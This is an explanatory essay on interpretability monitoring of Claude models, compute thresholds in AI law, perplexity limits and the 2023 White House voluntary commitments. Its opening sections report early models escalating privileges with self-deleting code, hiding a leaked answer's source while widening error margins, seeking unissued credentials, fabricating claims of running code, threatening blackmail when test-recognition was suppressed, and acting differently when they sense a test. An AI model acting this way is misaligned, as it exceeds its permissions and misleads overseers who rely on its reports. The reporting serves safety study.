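By 2026, Anthropic was monitoring the internal activity of commercial models during training. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes the filtering process. Researchers chose sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged training records in which one of these features was unusually active. A Claude model then sorted the flagged records into groups and removed groups with an innocent explanation, such as a story in which a character lies. People read the most worrying of the remaining records.

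In one record, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" became active while the model searched for files about how its work would be graded. In another, a feature for guilt and shame was active while the model emptied some files that it was supposed to delete but couldn't, because a bug had left it without a deletion tool. Emptying the files was a valid solution, but Anthropic worried that rewarding something the model represented as wrong might teach it to ignore other restrictions. The company fixed some of the training problems it found this way, but says it never rewarded or penalised the model based on its features.

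Anthropic also found two cases in which early versions of the model covered up what they had done. One version lacked permission to edit some files, so it inserted code that would run with greater privileges and designed the code to remove itself afterwards. The other came across the answer to its task in records it was supposed to avoid. It submitted the answer without saying where it came from, and widened the stated margin of error to make the result look less suspicious.

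The internal evidence in the second case helps show which parts of the model's behavior were accidental and which were deliberate. No worrying feature was active when the model wrote the search that exposed the answer. Features associated with cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion were active as the model chose the margin of error.

But researchers can't tell from a feature's label what the feature will make the model do, since an active feature for wrongdoing can precede either wrongdoing or a refusal. In a third episode, the model went looking for login credentials that nobody had given it. When researchers strongly amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model did so less, and often refused to continue.

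Later Claude models showed similar patterns. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that internal analysis indicated it was aware at the time that the actions were out of bounds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published that September, describes an early version that was asked to improve a computer opponent in a game. The model wrote that one strategy had won decisively "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into ordinary language, and the output described the model as inventing a story about having run the experiment.

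Anyone who knew the model couldn't run code could have spotted the false claim. The readout adds evidence, but not proof, that the model was not simply confused. Anthropic warns that an earlier tool of this kind could invent details, and gives more weight to concepts that keep recurring. Outsiders also can't repeat these experiments without access to the weights.

### When a model recognises a test

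The most important finding from inside recent models may be that they can recognise when they are being tested. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of some extreme test scenarios, including blackmail, for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the company explained that the model had often said it was in a test, and that it suspected the model had recognised tests in many cases without saying so.

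Interpretability tools let researchers look for this unspoken recognition of being tested. In automated safety tests of Mythos Preview, after removing scenarios that mentioned testing, Anthropic found signs of recognition in 7.6% of the model's turns, mostly unspoken, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In about 2,700 turns of ordinary coding work inside the company, it found such signs in only seven, or about 0.3%. These rates are uncertain because a separate probe for the same thing was noisy and agreed only weakly with the main method.

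The researchers then suppressed the internal signals of recognition in an early version of the model and repeated the tests. Bad behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model became more willing to help people misuse it. Deception rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Suppressing unrelated signals had less effect, so the increase was probably not just a side effect of tampering with the model.

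The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку*, a Russian-language news story, describes research on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic published in July 2026. The model played an email assistant that learns that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It never blackmailed the executive, but internal signals for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it answered. When the researchers switched these signals off, the model threatened to expose the executive in some trials.

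When a model recognises a test, the effect on the result can range from very small to large, depending on the scenario. Anthropic said in June 2026 that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity, but that the effects on its behaviour had been modest up to then.

Recognition of tests has since become more common. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes figures from the system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November. In 43% of its test conversations, internal readouts linked recognition of a test to a specific choice by the model, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages count whole conversations, so they can't be compared with the 7.6% of turns for Mythos Preview. cheema objects that the card gives little information about how recognition changed the model's behaviour,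 or in which direction. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the good results.

Researchers can sometimes measure the effect of test awareness from a model's behaviour alone. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that invited cheating, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. The results come from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

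The problem extends beyond Claude. In *Plan B for Alignment*, Brazilek and Ornament (2026) point to evidence that OpenAI's Astra model performs worse when a test appears to be about safety research.

### Planted deception and the natural kind

Detectors have scored high only on deception that researchers arranged. Training a model to misbehave on a trigger may create an unusually clear internal signal, as it did in the sleeper agents. Critics soon reported that simple probes did not carry over to misleading behaviour that nobody had intended. Some models trained to lie may not be lying, since Al Zami and colleagues cite work by Cooney and colleagues (2026), who found that such models often don't hold the belief they are supposed to be denying. Detectors based on internal activity did much worse on models whose beliefs Cooney's team had checked.

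Another weakness is that the test material may look like a test to the model. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used a probe to estimate how often this happens in standard deception scenarios. The probe classified as test-like every insider-trading prompt, 94.2% of the prompts in which a model might deliberately underperform, and 37% of those in a more realistic set. A detector trained on obvious tests may partly be detecting the test, so it could miss deception in ordinary use.

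The Mythos Preview cover-ups are closer to natural examples of deception because nobody planted them. But they were improvised attempts to finish a task, not long-term plans against the developer. Anthropic's monitoring of Fable 5.1's use inside the company found no long-term strategic deception. Researchers therefore have no confirmed natural example of the most feared behaviour, so they can't measure how often a detector would catch it. A model capable of such deception might also learn to change the signals that detectors rely on.

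### Compared with simply reading what the model writes

Reading a model's output can still detect lying better than internal detectors do. Al Zami and colleagues report that the best overall detector on Liars' Bench was another language model that read the transcript. It failed on denials of knowledge, where the text alone can't show whether the model is lying. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, a judge that read the models' written reasoning stayed accurate where internal detectors did not.

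Written reasoning also revealed much of what happened in the Mythos Preview cover-ups. The first model called its plan "sneaky", and the second wrote that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Internal analysis made the interpretation of these cases more certain, but the written reasoning alone would have alarmed a careful reader. The same is true of one of the most striking cases of test recognition. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how that model worked out which web research test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

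This advantage may not last. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could control what appeared in its written reasoning more reliably than almost any earlier Claude model, and took this as weak evidence that the reasoning may become harder to monitor. Tests of behaviour are losing value as models get better at recognising them. Internal methods don't depend on what a model reveals in writing, so they become more valuable as the alternatives weaken, even if they get no more accurate.

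### What it adds to a release decision

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated the model's risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, based on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research. The company also acknowledged that the model often suspected it was being tested, which made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company's August 2026 Risk Report gave the same concern as a reason to keep parallel lines of argument for safety rather than rely on behavioural tests alone.

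Analysis of models' internals has not been the deciding factor in Anthropic's releases or risk ratings. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release mainly because of its hacking abilities. In September it raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators caught these incidents and its own assessments missed them. Analysis of Mythos 5.1's internals found that the model sometimes recognized tests without saying so and knowingly fabricated information. Anthropic judged that neither behavior indicated significant misalignment, and released the model.

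## Training-compute thresholds as the trigger for regulation

Anthropic ran the tests on its Claude models by choice. A law that requires companies to test their models has to specify which models it covers before anyone knows what those models can do. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have mostly used compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model.

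### Why lawmakers chose compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute "currently is the most suitable metric" for identifying general-purpose models that deserve oversight. Their most important reason, which they say is also the most disputed, is that compute tracks risk. Researchers have found that a model's loss (its average error at predicting text) falls predictably as training compute rises, a pattern described by scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm if people misuse them or if the models pursue the wrong goals.

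Their other reasons are practical. Compute is a single number that is easy to calculate, and it doesn't go out of date the way benchmarks do. Developers have to plan their chips and budgets in advance, so they can estimate compute before training starts. A law can therefore require good security for the weights from the first day. A cloud company can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data.

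Training cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million in chip rental, at an optimistic price, and one of 10²⁵ about $7 million. A threshold at that level leaves out most start-ups and universities. It is also hard to evade, because a developer with a given set of algorithms can't cut compute without getting a worse model. By contrast, the developer might be able to lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less useful.

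Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as the best available "initial filter" for picking out models for closer examination, not as a decisive safety measure. Companies whose models exceed the threshold would notify the regulator, test the models and assess the risks, and the results would determine which safeguards they need. Regulators could require a few precautions based on compute alone, but should drop them if the tests show they are unnecessary. Heim and Koessler also think that most AI rules, such as those on copyright or discrimination in hiring, should not depend on compute.

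### How to count the operations

A simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute for a language model:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens (small pieces of text) in the training data. Processing a token takes roughly 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights then takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6 operations per parameter per token.

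Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is almost four times the European threshold of 10²⁵, but well under the 10²⁶ in American laws.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that December, needs more care. It has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. Only 37 billion parameters are active at a time, so that is the right value for N. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

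6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is therefore a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Someone who wrongly counted all 671 billion parameters would get about 6 × 10²⁵ and conclude that European law presumes the model to be risky.

DeepSeek reported that V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of the benchmarks it ran. If so, two models of similar ability, released five months apart, were on opposite sides of the European threshold, and Llama had used more than eleven times as much compute as V3.

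Regulators can also estimate compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training at the time of GPT-4, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. About 5,300 of them would need ten weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations. Real training runs take longer because the chips run below full speed, but a cloud company could still use its billing records to identify customers who might be near a threshold.

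### The laws

Five measures show how lawmakers have used the idea.

| Measure | Threshold in FLOP | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models that use biological sequence data | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶, plus a training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
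| California SB 53 | 10²⁶, with extra duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶, with a similar revenue test | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they were training, or planning to train, a model above the threshold. They also had to describe how they protected the weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

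The order was in force too briefly to provide more than very weak evidence about whether such a threshold works. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses a database of notable models in which the largest one released in 2024 is GPT-4o, at an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. No model in that database had crossed the order's main threshold of 10²⁶ by the end of 2024, though companies may have reported runs that were still in progress. A second federal rule that relied on 10²⁶, the AI Diffusion Framework on exports of chips and model weights, came out in Biden's last days in office, and the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

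The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and requires its provider to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold is harmless, and the Commission can designate a model below it that is just as capable. The Commission can also change the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 falls below the current threshold, so it is not covered automatically, but the Commission could decide to cover it.

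California's SB 1047 would have imposed heavier duties on developers of models above its 10²⁶ threshold than any of the other measures, including a safety plan before training and the ability to shut the model down. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold but mostly requires companies to publish information and report incidents, so a badly placed threshold does less damage.

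New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic supported all three state laws. He writes that transparency laws of this kind are "not enough", but were all that had seemed possible at the time.

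The federal government's interventions in 2026 were based on models' capabilities rather than their training compute. It asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models, and Hiscott and colleagues reported that the reason was the models' cyber capabilities, which can be judged without counting training operations.

### The same ability for less compute

A fixed threshold stops indicating how capable a model is if developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, collects three estimates of how fast this happens. The research group Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Amodei guessed that efficiency improves fourfold each year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold.

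At the slowest of these rates, a halving every eight months, the compute needed to train a given model falls about 23-fold in three years. A model that took 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023, just enough to reach the threshold in Biden's order, would have taken about 4.4 × 10²⁴ in October 2026, which is less than half the European threshold. At Amodei's rate, the reduction over three years would be 64-fold.

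Chips also get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, which is about a 2.7-fold increase in three years. If both trends held, a model that cost $70 million to train would cost a little over $1 million three years later. Far more organisations could then build it without coming near the threshold.

These averages may exaggerate what small developers gain. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that many improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his made-up example, a mixture-of-experts design saves almost nothing at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer far below the threshold would gain less from such a method than a leading lab would.

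Heim and Koessler anticipated the objection that more efficient algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. They reply that better algorithms are ordinary progress rather than a way to evade the rules, and that the link between compute and risk should weaken gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust. They are probably right that few developers would improve their algorithms just to avoid paperwork. But the developer's motive doesn't change how dangerous a model below the threshold is.

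Adjusting the threshold is also difficult, because there are good reasons to move it in either direction. Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But there may also be reasons to raise it, because more small organisations cross any given threshold as training gets cheaper, and regulators may learn that the models just above it are harmless.

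Distillation is a more direct way to get a capable model with little compute. A developer uses a large "teacher" model to generate text and trains a small "student" model on it. Suppose the teacher is Llama 3.1 405B and it generates 1 trillion tokens. Generating each token takes only 2 operations per parameter, so this step uses about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including the generated ones, takes another 7 × 10²³. The total of 1.5 × 10²⁴ is 15% of the European threshold, although the teacher took 3.8 × 10²⁵ to train.

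The preamble to the EU's AI Act suggests counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, but in this example that still leaves the student model far below the threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Such a rule can work only if the regulator can find out which teacher model a developer used.

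### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because the scaling laws were about that stage and post-training usually added only about 1%. In the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, it added 14%. They also recognised that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. By that estimate, good post-training could make a model with DeepSeek-V3's compute perform like one trained with 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold.

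This advice has held up poorly. Developers began to put much more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. It is the main method behind reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

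Measuring only pre-training can miss much of a model's capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A regulator who ranked those two models by pre-training compute would have given more attention to GPT-4.5, the weaker one.

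Transformer's article gives two reasons for the smaller run. OpenAI didn't have enough chips for a much bigger one, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. The chip shortage was temporary, and Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to return to larger pre-training runs. The second reason is a lasting problem for thresholds, because a FLOP used for one kind of training may add much more capability than a FLOP used for another.

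Lawmakers did not follow Heim and Koessler's advice on this point. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning and other later training in its count, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act also recommends a cumulative total. That is the better choice now that later training uses too much compute to ignore. But developers refine a single model many times and other companies refine it further, so someone has to keep recalculating the total, which Heim and Koessler had wanted to avoid.

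None of these laws counts the compute a model uses after training. A reasoning model can often solve harder problems if it generates more reasoning before answering. At 2 operations per parameter per token, a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters uses about 7.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning. A billion such answers take more than twice as much compute as training DeepSeek-V3. A user with plenty of chips could get better performance from a model than its developer saw in testing, and the figure for training compute would stay the same.

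### The critics and the defenders' reply

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against thresholds in July 2024. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), Cohere's summary of her case for policymakers, argues that compute is a poor guide to capability because data quality, model design and later refinement also matter. It adds that capability is a poor guide to risk, which depends heavily on what data a model has seen and how people use it. Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with those for low birth weight or for obstacles near airports, where the number has a direct and well-documented link to harm.

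Cohere supports its case with small models that outperform large ones. For example, Llama 3 8B does better than Falcon 180B, which has over 22 times as many parameters. But training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as parameters. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and the small Llama model on about 15 trillion, so Falcon used only about five times as much compute. That still supports Cohere's point, but much less strongly than the parameter counts suggest. Cohere also had a commercial interest, since its own models are among the smaller ones it praises.

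The company wrote that existing models were unlikely to meet the current thresholds, so regulators might overlook immediate risks. This was reasonable for the 10²⁶ threshold but wrong for the European one. Kumar and Manning put Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in 2023, at 5 × 10²⁵, five times the European threshold.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and describes existing laws inaccurately. They agree that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. Some abilities appear suddenly as loss falls, and a few get worse for a while. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. But a filter can be crude if a more careful test follows. Regulators in other areas also use such filters.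 The EU, for example, requires extra risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

This reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, whose developers run some unnecessary tests and learn that no further safeguards are needed. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because they never reach the second test. Better algorithms, distillation and reinforcement learning all add to this group. In the EU, the Commission can designate smaller models, which helps, but it first has to find out about their capabilities in some other way.

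### Too many models above the threshold

A fixed threshold may also cover more models than regulators can handle. Kumar and Manning counted about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, and two above 10²⁶. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10²⁵ (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (90% interval 45 to 148).

They assumed that the total compute for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with three times as much weight on the lower one. For 2025 and 2026, they assigned 40% of the total to training models for public release, and for the two years after that, 30%. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions they found in data from 2017 to 2023.

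The forecast does not directly predict how many models the EU will regulate. Some models above the threshold will never be available in Europe, and some image or video generators may not count as general-purpose. But the database leaves out less prominent models, and companies that modify someone else's model may have duties of their own. The data also end before reasoning models changed how labs allocate their compute. GPT-5's smaller pre-training run shows that individual models can stop growing even while total spending rises.

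If the forecast is roughly right, the European threshold will come to cover many models that are years behind the frontier, while newer, more efficient models with greater abilities stay below it.

### Company size and distance from the frontier

Kumar and Manning also examined a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 (90% range 6 to 35), a number steady enough for a regulator to plan its staff around.

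The disadvantage of setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run is that a company's duties would depend on what its rivals do. Suppose the largest run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵. If another lab then trains a model with 5 × 10²⁷, the threshold rises to 5 × 10²⁶, and a new model trained with 10²⁶ would no longer be covered, although it would be just as dangerous as before. Developers would also need to know how much compute the leading lab had used, which that lab may want to keep secret.

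Lawmakers can instead base a threshold on the developer's revenue. SB 53 applies its fullest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. Accountants can check revenue easily, and unlike the compute needed to train a model, it doesn't fall when algorithms improve. But revenue is an even cruder measure of danger than compute. A well-funded start-up may train a very capable model before it sells anything, and a lab that gives its weights away may never earn much from them. Because SB 53 requires both high revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, its revenue test can only exempt developers, not extend the law to dangerous models trained with less compute.

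### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that labs should instead compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen in training. The logarithm of perplexity is the pre-training loss. OpenAI measures this loss on its own computer code, where GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and a later model scored 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the later model as if it were choosing between 2.1.

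That small difference came with a very large change in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning. The model at 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their methods for understanding and monitoring AI reach a specific milestone.

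Perplexity corrects one of the main faults of compute thresholds, because it falls when a better algorithm produces a stronger base model from the same number of operations. This matters more if progress is speeding up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is an analysis of OpenAI's figures, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In those figures, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, or seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

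The cause of the acceleration determines what it means for compute thresholds. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the most likely explanation is that OpenAI, after failing for two years to scale up pre-training, solved its problems and applied two years of research and spare computing capacity all at once. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in small part to AI doing the research. A compute threshold would have detected the drop in loss only to the extent that bigger training runs, rather than better methods, caused it, and the loss figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

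The measurements may also be less precise than they look on the graph. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

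Different tokenizers also make it hard to compare labs. Suppose two models predict the same 100-byte passage equally well, with a total loss of 20. If one lab's tokenizer splits the passage into 25 tokens and the other's splits it into 20, the first model has a loss of 0.8 per token and the second has a loss of 1.0, which looks much worse. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead solves this, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has suggested that labs may need to do so. Microsoft could already report a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to OpenAI's test data. Other labs would need to agree on a shared test set and keep it out of their training data.

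Perplexity is no better than pre-training compute at reflecting the gains from reinforcement learning or thinking time. OpenAI acknowledges that written reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity although they came out almost three years apart, so a perplexity limit would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period.

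Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to Lorica, Anthropic worries that a cap on pre-training would push labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Labs could also use the wait to find better training methods, then improve very quickly once the limit was lifted.

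A perplexity limit would be harder to write into law than a compute threshold, because a developer can forecast its model's loss but can't confirm it until training is under way. Nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which score, so a limit of 0.70, or any other number, would be a guess about danger, as the 10²⁵ compute threshold was. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

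### Testing what a model can do

The most direct alternative is to test models for dangerous abilities. Heim and Koessler agree that such tests are a better guide to risk than compute, but the tests are expensive and cannot be run until there is a model to test. A regulator therefore cannot use them to decide which training runs need protection against theft from the start. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could also make little effort to bring out a model's abilities, and some models can recognise when they are being tested.

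Amodei's June 2026 proposal would require models above a compute threshold to be tested by a qualified third party for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release. Amodei compares this to the US Federal Aviation Administration's requirement that aircraft pass safety checks.

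Amodei's proposal gives compute the same limited role that Heim and Koessler gave it two years earlier, but makes a badly set threshold more serious. A capable model below the threshold escapes some reporting duties under SB 53, whereas under Amodei's plan it would escape the only test that could stop its release. His essay does not give a figure for the threshold. Any figure would need regular revision, or the plan would need another way to bring small but unusually capable models into testing.

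## Voluntary commitments made by AI companies to governments

In the summer of 2023, no American law required companies to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, so the White House asked them for promises instead. On 21 July, President Biden announced that seven companies had made them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the official White House text, lists eight commitments.

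1. Red-team models, using both staff and outside experts, for risks such as help with weapons, hacking and self-replication.
2. Share information with governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal employees.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. Develop watermarks or similar methods that let people recognise AI-generated sound and images.
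6. Publish a report on each significant new model, including its limitations and the results of safety tests.
7. Prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so they did not apply to GPT-4. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

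Hardly anyone claimed at the time that the commitments would be enough. The official text calls them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden described them as "real" and "concrete" but also said that managing the risks would require new laws. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* presented them as practical material for governments already considering legislation. Michael Depp (2023), a researcher at the think tank CNAS, complained that the administration's work on AI safety consisted mostly of nonbinding statements and voluntary frameworks, and said that going further would take an act of Congress.

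Supporters and critics therefore agreed that legislation should come next, but Congress did not pass it. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described voluntary commitments as still the main way of putting AI safety measures into practice. The commitments had been a stopgap, but they had become the policy without anyone arguing that they were adequate.

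### Why a company might keep an unenforced promise

A company may keep a promise that no law enforces because breaking it would damage its reputation. To use invented figures, if keeping the promise costs $10 million and being caught breaking it would cost $50 million in lost business, self-interest alone favours keeping it only when the chance of being caught is above 20%. A promise therefore has little force when it is too vague to break or when outsiders cannot see whether the company has kept it.

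Employees can see more than outsiders. Transformer quotes a whistleblower who told the Washington Post that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. A public promise gives such a person a standard to hold the employer to. Customers can also apply pressure if they care about safety and can switch suppliers.

Voluntary commitments can also let companies try out a practice so that lawmakers can see what it costs and whether it works before making it compulsory. Several people told Transformer that this was an advantage of the 2023 commitments, along with speed and flexibility. The administration did use them this way. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) states that Biden's executive order of October 2023 "built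 on" them. The order's rule on sharing red-teaming results made part of the first two commitments compulsory.

Finally, a false promise may be illegal even if no law required the company to make it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) notes that the commitments had no enforcement terms. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had previously treated companies' broken public promises as deception. Specific promises are again easier to enforce, because a regulator can show that a company published no safety report much more easily than that it failed to "prioritise" research.

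### Sixteen companies, thirty indicators

Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Many of them did not compete at the frontier, and the White House's revised *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best one. The revised text also recognised that companies' responsibilities differ with their role in developing AI. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

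The most thorough check on all of them is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), which splits the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their wording. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees have access.

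A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

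Wang and colleagues reported a mean score of 52%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

The worst results were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, and only Anthropic documented a programme against insider threats. The score for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses was also low, at 34%, which is surprising because a company that offers such rewards has good reason to advertise them.

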